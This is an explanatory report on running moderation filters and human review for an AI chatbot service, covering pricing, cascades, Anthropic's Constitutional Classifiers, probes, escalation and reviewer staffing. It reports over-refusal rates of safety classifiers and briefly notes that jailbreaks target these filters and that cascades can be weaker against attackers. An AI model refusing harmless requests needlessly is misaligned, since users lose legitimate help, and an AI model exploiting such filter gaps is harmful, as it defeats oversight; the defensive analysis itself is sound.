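A firm that does not want to run its own machines can rent a filter, but suppliers bill in different units. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a price of $0.15 per 1,000 "text units" for content filters, and the same price for blocking topics that the customer chooses. If every message and reply counted as one unit, the content filters would cost the firm about $110,000 a year, and adding topic blocking would double that. Prices may differ by region. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, on its European site, listed about €0.26 per 1,000 units.

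Google Cloud's *Model Armor* is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million. If we assume that an exchange averages 500 tokens, the firm in the example would use up its free allowance in about six minutes and then pay about $18,000 a year.

Under the terms in Microsoft's *Content Safety*, each billing record covers up to 1,000 characters, so a text of 7,500 characters counts as eight records. A firm whose users paste in long documents should measure typical lengths before it compares quotes.

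The length of the policy also affects the cost of running gpt-oss-safeguard. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens for the smaller version, and half that for jobs that can wait. If the policy is 1,000 tokens long and the exchange is 500, each check uses 1,500 input tokens, and a million checks a day cost $105 for input alone. Two-thirds of that is for rereading the policy. A firm could save money by writing a short policy for each feature instead of one long policy for everything.

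OpenAI's free filter is the obvious place to start. On a mix of harms like the one in BELLS-O, it would miss about 300 of the example's 1,000 harmful replies a day, while Qwen3Guard-8B would miss about 42. At $13,000 to $26,000 a year, Qwen3Guard-8B would cost roughly 14 to 28 cents for each extra harmful reply it caught. That seems good value for most firms, though the gap between the two filters could be smaller on their own traffic.

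### Testing a filter on the firm's own traffic

The false-positive rates in BELLS-O are too imprecise for a service of this size. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. In the example, that would mean about 13,000 false alarms a day, enough to overwhelm the reviewers. By the same statistical method, a firm would need to test about 3,800 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

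Those samples are easy to collect, because nearly all of the firm's traffic is harmless. The firm can run the filter on a few thousand past exchanges and have people review only the exchanges it flags. The detection rate is harder to measure, because a random sample of 3,800 exchanges would contain only about four harmful ones. The firm therefore has to collect harmful examples from user reports, its own red-teaming and public datasets.

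The firm also has to decide how suspicious a text must be before the filter flags it. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. If they had not, the detection rate on prompts would have been 82.3% instead of 94.9%. Counting it as harmful caused no extra false alarms in the tests, but the tests deliberately left out borderline prompts. A firm whose users discuss politics or medicine should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

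One round of testing is not enough because suppliers change their filters. AWS, for example, applies some updates to its guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing them.

### Cascades

A cascade allows a firm to use an expensive filter without running it on everything. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first filter, c₂ is the cost of the second, and p is the share of exchanges that the first passes on.

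Suppose the first filter costs a third as much per exchange as the second and passes on 10% of exchanges. The average cost is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second filter on everything, a saving of 57%. The first filter accounts for 77% of the remaining cost because it checks every exchange. Halving its price would cut the total by 38%, compared with 12% for halving the number of exchanges it passes on.

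In the running example, the firm could check replies with Qwen3Guard-8B on one chip for $36 a day and send the suspicious ones to GPT-5.2. If 2% of replies were sent on, the second filter would cost $19 a day and the whole cascade about $20,000 a year, compared with $347,000 for running GPT-5.2 on every reply.

Blocking an exchange only when two filters both flag it makes false alarms rarer, because both filters have to make the same mistake, but a harmful exchange gets through if either filter misses it. Two filters with detection rates of 95.8% and 95.4% would together catch about 91% of harmful exchanges if their errors were independent. The firm can recover some of the lost detection by setting the first filter to pass more exchanges to the second, which costs little and does not interrupt the user.

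Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the same formula at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The best of their cheap first stages cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy on a fixed set of tests. They warn that a cascade may do worse against people trying to beat it, because the strong filter never checks what the cheap one lets through.

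### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used these methods to make one set of filters much cheaper to run. These filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, used one filter for prompts and another for replies. It blocked most jailbreaks, but according to Anthropic it added 23.7% to computing costs and led the model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. In the running example, that would be about 3,800 needless refusals a day.

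Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt, because a reply such as "yes, that would work" is hard to judge without the question. The new design more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more because a larger model had to read the replies.

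They then built a cascade. Its first filter cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, the figures used above. The cascade and other improvements together reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second filter accounted for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

In the final version, a linear probe replaced the first filter. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses the internal activations the model has already computed, so it takes almost no extra compute. The researchers tested this version on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

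With c₁ close to zero and p at 5.5%, the formula gives an average cost of about 0.055 × c₂, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 × c₂. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Version | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
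| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a fortyfold reduction in computation, compares the final version with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold, so the final version uses about 3.5% as much computation. If the first design added 23.7% to the computation required, the final version would add about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds roughly 1%.

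Anthropic's comparison of the final 0.05% refusal rate with the original 0.38% overstates the improvement. The researchers' own rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The probe made the system much cheaper to run and harder to bypass, but slightly increased refusals. In the running example, 0.05% would be 500 refusals a day.

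A deploying firm cannot buy this system and use it with another company's model. A firm that builds on Claude may benefit from it, but only for requests about the weapons it covers.

### How linear probes work, and why most firms cannot use them

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the content is harmful. The probability is σ(w · a + b), where a is the activations, w is the weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

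Running a probe takes very little computing. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is more complicated because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, so a simple method would penalise the probe for rating a harmless opening as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a refusal. Both changes helped, as did using activations from all of the model's layers.

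The resulting probe was almost as good as the Haiku-based filter on a fixed set of past attacks, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either one alone.

A probe reads a model's activations, but a provider's API normally returns only text, so a firm that rents a model cannot use one. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can train a probe if it has labelled examples and people with the skills to do it, but it would have to retrain the probe whenever it changed the model. For other firms, the closest substitute is a small specialised filter at the front of a cascade.

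Firms with access to the model's internals can also use an option between a probe and a full filter. In the earlier study at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues retrained only a copy of the model's last layer, which reused all the earlier computation. They said this added about 4% to the cost of running the model, an illustrative figure because the true one is confidential. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate filter that added 25%. A probe, at an illustrative 0.1%, did about as well as a separate filter that added 2%. None of these had faced attackers targeting them directly.

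### Checking a reply while the user reads it

Checking the input need not delay the user much, because the firm can run a small filter while the model starts on its answer. Replies are harder to check, because the user sees nothing until the end if the firm waits for the complete text. If the firm instead displays the reply as the model writes it, some harmful text may appear before the filter detects it.

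Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the prompt, then checks the reply a few tokens at a time as the model generates it. Once it flags something, the rest of the reply is blocked. To keep the repeated checks affordable, it reuses its computations from the earlier text.

A firm that rents a general-purpose model as a filter may not get that saving. If it checks a reply in five equal pieces and rereads from the beginning each time, it pays to process 15 pieces instead of five, which triples that part of the bill. The firm should ask its supplier the price for text the model has already processed. On Amazon's August price list, that price is a tenth of the normal input price for some OpenAI models.

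Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces would stop nearly 0.5% of harmless five-piece replies if its errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated because the pieces come from the same reply, but the firm should still measure the false-positive rate for whole replies.

A probe can produce a score as each token is generated, while a separate filter is always at least one step behind. A firm without a probe can delay the displayed reply by a sentence or two to give a fast filter time to finish. This works with Qwen3Guard-8B, which took 0.13 seconds per reply in the tests, but users would notice the delay if the filter were GPT-5.2.

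### When a filter fails

Filters sometimes time out or return an error. A general-purpose model can also fail by writing a refusal or an explanation where the software expects a one-word verdict. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about 276 of the 1,400 moderation prompts, and BELLS-O excluded those prompts when calculating the model's detection rate of 62%. The larger gpt-oss-120b gave a verdict every time. A provider may also block the check itself because the text is so harmful. BELLS-O counted that as a flag, and a firm's software should do the same.

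The firm has to decide in advance whether to let exchanges through when the filter is down, as Microsoft does, or block them. If the filter in the example failed for an hour, about 42,000 exchanges would take place, and about 42 of them would be harmful. Blocking everything would stop about 1,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

For ordinary harms, a firm can easily defend letting traffic through while the filter is unavailable, if it keeps a copy and checks it afterwards. Checking an hour's traffic with Qwen3Guard-8B in large batches would cost less than a dollar and show which accounts need attention. A product for children, or an assistant that can spend a user's money, should probably stop instead.

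A backup filter makes the choice less stark. OpenAI's free filter misses a lot, but it caught about 70% of harmful replies in the BELLS-O tests. The backup should come from a different supplier or run on different machines, or the same fault may disable both.

The most dangerous failure produces no error message, such as when a bad update makes the filter label everything harmless. To catch this, the firm can send a known harmful message through the system every few minutes and raise an alarm if the filter misses it. It should also monitor the share of traffic that the filter flags. If that share is normally 0.2% and suddenly falls to zero, the filter is most likely broken.

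## Deciding which cases go to human reviewers

A firm can have people review the exchanges its filters flag, but their time is expensive, so it has to choose which ones they see. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare harmful exchanges are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Let b be the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

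precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator counts the harmful exchanges the filter flags, and the denominator counts everything it flags. The table applies the formula to the running example, where b is 0.1%, using a detection rate of 95%. All the figures are illustrative.

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged per day | Harmless exchanges flagged per day | Total flags | Precision |
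|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 1,949 | 49% |
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 3,947 | 24% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 | 9% |
| 6.9% | 950 | 68,931 | 69,881 | 1.4% |

In the BELLS-O tests, the filters with the 0.3% and 6.9% false-positive rates had similar detection rates, but the second would produce about 18 times as many flags. Even if the first filter caught every harmful exchange, its precision would rise only from 24% to 25%.

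The base rate matters just as much, and the firm usually knows it only roughly. Josue Rodriguez (2026) gives the example of a filter with 95% detection and 5% false positives, which has a precision of 16% when 1% of items are harmful. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, less than 2% of the items this filter flagged would be harmful. For the filter with the 0.3% false-positive rate, precision would be 76% if 1% of exchanges were harmful and 3% if only 0.01% were.

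A small test cannot show which row of the table a filter belongs in. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged none of 300 harmless messages, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, because a filter with that rate has roughly a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Companies seldom publish how precise their filters are on real traffic. OpenAI (2026) partly addressed this in November with the model card for its new image classifier, which covers how the company built and tested the classifier and includes a section on precision. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. ROOST has some interest in the launch going well because its free moderation software includes the classifier.

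Much of that difference arises because precision depends on how common abusive images are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of other images. If half the images in the test set are abusive, its precision is 99%. If one in 10,000 of a firm's uploads is abusive, its precision on those uploads is under 1%.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that on user-uploaded images, a flag from the new classifier was about twice as likely to be right as one from its existing tool. This is almost the same finding as the 48% drop in flags, because if 52 flags contain as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 1.9. A firm with similar traffic that switched from the old tool could roughly halve its queue. But the length of that queue can't be worked out from this comparison, since precision could have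 doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Among early users, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a firm may confirm a flag without banning anyone. A new customer should plan for a range at least this wide until it has tried the classifier on its own uploads.

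Reviewers who see only flagged images also cannot correct the classifier's misses. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. If the test images are representative, a firm that reviews only flagged images would carry this inequality into its reviewers' decisions without seeing it. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but lengthen the review queue.

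### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a filter has made a decision about an exchange, and the probability that it is wrong is q. An error costs the firm E and a review costs R. Leaving the decision alone costs q × E on average. If reviewers are always right, sending the case to one costs R. A review is therefore worthwhile when q × E is greater than R, which means when

q > R / E

If a review costs $1 and an error costs $5, the firm should review any decision with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share e of these cases wrong, the threshold rises to R / E + e, because the firm still bears the cost of their errors. Here R is the cost of a review and E is the cost of an error.

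The rule uses the probability that the *decision* is wrong, not the probability that the exchange is harmful. If a flagged exchange has a 24% chance of being harmful, blocking it has a 76% chance of being wrong, and letting it through has a 24% chance. The two mistakes also seldom cost the same. If a review costs R, a missed harm costs M and a wrongful block costs B, a review has a lower expected cost than both automatic options only when the probability of harm is between R / M and 1 − R / B.

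If a review costs $1, a wrongful block $2 and a missed harm $100, a person should review cases with a 1% to 50% chance of being harmful. The firm should let through anything below that range and block anything above it. If a wrongful block costs less than a review, the firm should leave every decision to the software. This will often be true of an assistant's replies, because a user who loses one harmless answer can usually rephrase the question, whereas a wrongful account suspension costs much more.

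E should include only the losses that a reviewer can still prevent. Reviewers read a flagged exchange after the reply has been shown or withheld, so they cannot take back a scam script that the user has already seen. Their review can still lead the firm to suspend the account, contact a user in danger or restore access to someone it wrongly blocked. If a reviewer can no longer do anything useful, a serious harm may justify a faster filter but not a review.

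If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, the threshold falls to 1%, so the firm should review even decisions that are very probably right. In the running example, a flagged exchange that the firm let through has a 24% chance of being harmful, so the firm should review all 3,947 flagged exchanges. Reviewing the other 996,000 or so would still not be worthwhile, because they contain only 50 missed harms, roughly one in 20,000. A miss would have to cost about 20,000 times as much as a review to justify reading them all.

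### Predicting which decisions are wrong

To apply the rule, the firm needs an estimate of q for each case. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to provide one. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that checks whether online videos are suitable to appear beside advertisements.

They first had a language model classify each item as "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "inconclusive". Then they collected three kinds of signal about its answer:

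- the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, including the gap between the top two
- the confidence it reported when asked, from 0 to 100
- whether it answered "inconclusive", and if so whether it lacked evidence or the policy did not cover the case

A simple regression combined these signals into a probability that the answer was correct. If the probability fell below a threshold, the case went to a person.

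The two "inconclusive" answers are useful even without the regression, because they help decide who should handle a case. A case with missing context can go to an experienced reviewer, while a case the policy does not cover should go to whoever writes the policy. Otherwise reviewers may keep settling the same question in different ways. The researchers also tried having the model reason step by step before answering, but this made it more confident without making its confidence more reliable.

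They tested the method on two datasets. One contains 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the customers it might drive away. By these estimates, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error.

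On the texts, the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $132 with the best simpler method to $38, and the number of cases sent to human reviewers fell from 331 to 148. The simpler method used only the gap between the model's top two answers.

### Recalculating the saving

The fall to $38 depends on a mistake in the paper's cost formula. The formula assigns a cost of E to each wrong answer the system trusts, R to each needless review, and R − E to each review that catches an error. Subtracting E counts the saving from a caught error twice, because that error is already excluded from the wrong answers that cost E.

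The paper's published figures allow a recalculation, though the paper does not report these results. Never escalating costs $127 for the 150 errors in the test set, or about 85 cents each. At a ratio of 0.64, a review costs 54 cents. The paper's formula gives $38 for 148 reviews only if about 100 of them caught an error, which leaves 50 errors undetected. The missed errors then cost $42 and the reviews $80, for a total of $122.

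The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that reviewers are always right. In the last column, the counts are the same but an error costs 100 times as much as a review.

| Policy for GPT-4o-mini's answers | Errors missed | Reviews | Cost at the paper's ratio | Cost, in reviews, if an error costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 150 | 0 | $127 | 15,000 |
| Best simpler method | 47 | 331 | $219 | about 5,000 |
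| Bachar and colleagues' method | 50 | 148 | $122 | about 5,150 |
| Review everything | 0 | about 900 | about $490 | about 900 |

The method is still a clear improvement on the simpler one because it catches almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But the saving compared with having no reviewers mostly disappears, falling to about $5. At this ratio, a review needs at least a 64% chance of catching an error to pay for itself, and about 68% of the reviews caught one.

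GPT-4o-mini was also the most favourable case for escalation. By the same calculation, escalation cost about the same as never escalating for two of the other six models tested on the texts, and clearly more for four, up to about $164. On the videos, the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $37 to $22, but a plain count gives about $56, compared with $42 for never escalating.

These totals may understate how well the method can work, because the researchers also used the faulty formula to choose the threshold. Counting the saving twice makes a review look worthwhile once the chance of error reaches 32%, instead of 64%, so the system probably sent too many cases to human reviewers.

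In the paper's check on other cost ratios, the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini goes from 78 to 38 and then to 178 as reviews become more expensive relative to errors. This is a separate problem, because the researchers say they kept the threshold fixed, and more expensive reviews could then only have raised the cost. The ranking of the methods is more believable than any of the dollar amounts.

A ratio of 0.64 is also an odd choice for testing escalation. If the firm believes that a yes-or-no answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, it can reverse the answer at no cost and cut that chance to 30%. When a review costs more than half as much as an error, and both kinds of error cost the same, reversing an answer that is probably wrong is always cheaper than reviewing it. An "inconclusive" answer has no opposite, so it would still need a person or a default. Human review makes much more sense when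 errors are expensive. If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, reviewing everything is the cheapest policy on this test set, as the last column shows.

That would not be true of a million ordinary exchanges, because Bachar and colleagues removed many correct answers from the test set to get enough errors to study, which left about one in six answers wrong. Their method escalated about 6% of the remaining correct answers. At that rate, using it on all the traffic in the running example would send some 64,000 correct decisions a day to reviewers. A firm would do better to use it only on exchanges that a filter has already flagged, and would have to retrain it on those. The method also needs a model whose API returns the probabilities behind each answer.

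### Comparing people with models

The 1,500 videos come from an earlier study at the same company, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with professional reviewers. The task was brand safety, or keeping advertisements away from content the advertiser wants to avoid. Reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video, and a senior colleague checked a large sample of their labels.

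The models received each video's key frames, thumbnail, transcript and accompanying text. They answered concrete questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict. Using several kinds of input mattered because 89% of the risky videos showed signs of risk in more than one of text, images and sound.

Bachar and colleagues ran a partly newer set of models on the same videos, and the models were right about 80% to 90% of the time. The paper's cost figures imply that human review costs about 60 cents per video, or $900 for the whole set. A full human review would therefore correct between 150 and 300 errors, at $3 to $6 each. The paper estimates the loss from an error at less than a dollar, so an advertiser that accepted its estimates would leave most of the work to the model, but a firm that could be sued over an error would give more of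 it to people.

For text, a human review at 54 cents costs more than 500 times as much as GPT-5.2's check of a reply in BELLS-O, which cost about a tenth of a cent. Even if human reviewers were much more accurate, that would not justify having them read everything.

The accuracy figures carry over less well to a chatbot, because 55% of the videos were risky and harmful chatbot exchanges are much rarer in the running example. If a model were right 85% of the time on both risky and safe items, about 87% of its flags on these videos would be correct. In the running example, it would flag 850 harmful exchanges and 149,850 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The models are also old now, and their answers were judged against the reviewers' own labels, which makes it hard for a model to get credit when it is right and the reviewers are wrong.

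### Keeping the queue manageable

The filter with a 0.3% false-positive rate gives the firm 3,947 flags a day. The firm can add a second filter, as in a cascade, to reduce that number before anyone reads the flagged items. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement inside the company, where small, fast classifiers choose what a slower reasoning model will check. Sometimes that model runs in the background so the user does not have to wait.

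Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the harmful exchanges and clears 90% of the false alarms. The queue would shrink to about 1,200 a day, and three-quarters of the flags in it would be correct, but 48 harmful exchanges a day would no longer reach reviewers. Clearing 90% may be optimistic, because the first filter has already misclassified these harmless exchanges.

If the queue is still longer than the reviewers can handle, they should start with the cases where the expected loss, q × E, is highest. Sorting by the filter's confidence alone would put a near-certain insult ahead of a possible suicide threat. If the insult has a 60% chance of needing action and ignoring it would cost $5, the expected loss is $3. If the possible threat has a 5% chance of needing action and ignoring it would cost $500, the expected loss is $25, so reviewers should look at it first.

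Reviewers often need the account's recent history as well as the flagged text. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* describes how hijacked social media accounts posted child abuse material in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2024. Automated systems flagged the posts, and prosecutors had to read around 2,300 referrals before dropping them because the account owners had done nothing wrong. More precise filters would not have helped, since the abuse material was real, but signs of a takeover, such as a login from a new country, might have.

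Reviewers should also spend some time on exchanges that nothing flagged, because otherwise the firm cannot tell what its filters miss. User reports are a poor substitute for this review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) notes that some users do not report content they were looking for, and that rare harms produce too few reports to track. It recommends estimating the true rate of violations from random samples in which every item has a known chance of selection.

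With a plain random sample, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged exchanges to find one missed harm. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found in simulations that stratified sampling is much more efficient. In stratified sampling, the firm groups exchanges by a classifier's estimate of how likely they are to be harmful, samples the higher-scoring groups more heavily, and then scales each group's results to its real size.

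Suppose the 5,000 most suspicious unflagged exchanges contain 30 of the day's 50 missed harms. Reviewing 500 of them at random would find about three, each representing ten. Finding three in a random sample of all unflagged exchanges would take about 60,000 reviews. The other 20 missed harms are scattered among the 991,000 exchanges that the classifier scored as less suspicious. To estimate their number, the firm also needs a large sample from that group, which a model can label first so that people read only the doubtful cases. This model should be different from the filter, or it may well miss the same harms.

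## Staffing and running human review

In the running example, the filter with a 0.3% false-positive rate sends 3,947 exchanges a day to human reviewers. If each takes three minutes to read and decide, that makes 197 hours of work a day. Two formulas turn the hours into a number of people:

people on duty = cases × minutes per case / (60 × productive hours per shift)

people employed = people on duty × 7/5 / (1 − absence)

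Suppose an eight-hour shift contains six productive hours after breaks, meetings and training. The firm then needs 33 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days in seven, and holidays and illness take up a fifth of those days, the firm has to employ 58. All of these assumptions are illustrative.

### What changes the headcount

The table varies one assumption at a time and rounds people up.

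| Situation | Hours of review per day | On duty | Employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,947 cases, three minutes each | 197 | 33 | 58 |
| One minute each | 66 | 11 | 20 |
| Five minutes each | 329 | 55 | 96 |
| Ten minutes each | 658 | 110 | 192 |
| A second filter leaves 1,200 cases | 60 | 10 | 18 |
| A second filter leaves one case in six | 33 | 6 | 10 |

Each extra minute per case requires about 19 more employees. Three minutes is more than enough to review a single insult but may be too little for a conversation of forty messages, so the firm should time reviewers on real cases before hiring.

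A second automated check saves more than any other measure in the table. The one described in the previous section would leave 1,200 cases a day, enough to require 18 employees. To manage with ten, the firm could send reviewers only one case in six from the original queue, or 658 a day. That is fewer than the 950 harmful exchanges in that queue, so the software would have to settle obvious violations as well as obvious false alarms. Reviewers would get only the doubtful cases, which take longer. If each took five minutes, the firm would need 16 employees instead of ten.

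Covering several languages makes a team less efficient. Suppose 90% of the queue is in English and ten other languages have 1% each. Each small language brings only two hours of work a day, but somebody who reads it has to be on duty, which takes two employees per language. The firm would need about 72 people instead of 58. If the language specialists also read English, they can spend the rest of their shifts on the main queue, and the firm avoids most of the extra cost. Machine translation is cheaper still, but it can lose the slang or irony on which a decision depends.

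Night cover is hardest for small teams. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. An employee works about four shifts a week once absences are counted, so this takes five or six people. A team of 58 can manage this through its rota, but a team of ten would need half its staff for it. Keeping two reviewers on duty, so that nobody handles a suicide threat alone, takes 11 employees however short the queue is. Most flagged exchanges can wait until morning, so a small firm could reasonably send only the urgent ones to an on-call specialist at night.

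The basic calculation also leaves almost no slack. Thirty-three reviewers can handle 3,960 cases a day, which is 13 more than arrive. If one day is 10% busier than usual, 382 cases go unread, and with spare capacity for only 13 a day, the team would take about a month to catch up. With 37 reviewers on duty and 65 employed, the team could handle up to 4,440 cases a day and would clear the extra cases the same day.

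### Roles in a review team

Front-line reviewers need people they can pass difficult cases to, and the firm needs someone to check the reviewers' work. Here is one possible team for the full queue, again with invented workloads.

| Role | Main job | Workload | Employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line reviewer | Decides flagged cases under written rules | 3,947 cases a day, 3 minutes each | 58 |
| Specialist | Decides cases that need expertise, such as suicide threats or extremism | 79 cases a day, 15 minutes each | 6 |
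| Quality auditor | Judges a sample of decisions again | 197 cases a day, 3 minutes each | 3 |
| Appeals reviewer | Reconsiders decisions that users contest | 60 cases a day, 10 minutes each | 3 |
| Policy writer | Settles questions the rules do not cover and updates the filters' instructions | Weekdays | 2 |

The last four roles add 14 people, not counting team leaders. A very small firm can combine some of these jobs, but the auditor should not report to the manager responsible for clearing the queue, because that manager has a reason to prefer quick decisions to correct ones.

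Sampling unflagged exchanges for missed harms also requires staff. Reading 500 a day would occupy about seven more employees, but 500 a week is probably enough for a firm this size and would occupy only one.

### Employees or contractors

Contractors suit a queue whose length may change suddenly. If the firm installs the second filter and its needs fall from 58 people to 18, it can end a contract more easily than it can dismiss 40 employees. An outsourcing company may also have reviewers who read languages the firm rarely needs.

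Social media companies have long used contractors to review content. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta has paid moderators from companies like Accenture to review posts by hand, and it now plans to use fewer of them.

Outsourcing chatbot review also gives strangers access to users' private conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, to rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. These contractors work on improving the product, but moderators who enforce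 rules have the same access and often need more. For example, someone judging a possible suicide threat may need the details that a privacy filter would remove.

A sensible compromise is to employ the specialists, auditors, appeals reviewers and policy writers directly and use contractors for some of the front-line review. The firm should show each reviewer only as much of a conversation as the decision requires, log who opens each conversation, and tell users plainly that people may read what they write.

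### Pay and working conditions

The best recent figures on pay in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, who train, test and correct AI systems for contractors of large technology companies, and in-depth interviews with 15 people. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance.

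Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay further. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits unpaid for another eight earns an average of $11.76 an hour.

The workers also reported conditions that make mistakes more likely. About 87% said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. Among those whose employer set an estimated time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union's survey may attract the workers with the most complaints, and data work covers much more than moderation, so the percentages may not hold for moderators in general. But a firm that buys review from a contractor should ask about these conditions, because it will bear the consequences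 of the errors.

A reviewer who earns $15 an hour and works six productive hours in an eight-hour shift costs $20 per productive hour, so a three-minute review costs $1 in wages. Pay abroad can be far lower. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that Meta has cut costs by outsourcing moderation to Kenya, where critics have called its longtime partner Sama a "sweatshop" over its treatment of workers. Her outlet, Futurism, has also reported that OpenAI paid people in the developing world $2 an hour to look at extremely disturbing material. At that wage, the same three-minute review costs about 13 cents.

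Higher-paid offices also have problems. TikTok moderators in London told The Independent that the company tracks targets strictly and that employees are "pitted against each other". According to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026), about 400 of these moderators lost their jobs before Christmas 2025, in a redundancy process that began a week before they were due to vote on forming a collective bargaining unit. TikTok has called the dismissed staff's legal claims of union-busting "baseless".

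### The contractors who rate Copilot's images

People who do not work in moderation may also see harmful material. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe how at least hundreds of contractors help improve Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. A contractor sees a user's request, the picture the user uploaded and two edited versions, and chooses the better edit. Microsoft instructs contractors to trust their first impression.

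Many of the requests are sexual. Users ask Copilot to shorten a real woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and the contractor, who sees the faces uncensored, has to judge which picture does so more convincingly. Other contractors reported pro-anorexia requests on an internal message board, and one described a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive image of a group of young girls.

Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) recounts that Microsoft told 404 Media it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, "including to improve our products and enforce our code of conduct". However, Cox found that the contractors reading Copilot prompts were asked to rate quality, not to flag offensive content. That seems a waste, since they read a sample of real traffic and are well placed to notice what the filters have missed. A firm that employs raters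 should let them send a case to the moderators with one click, skip it without losing pay, and use the same counselling as the moderators.

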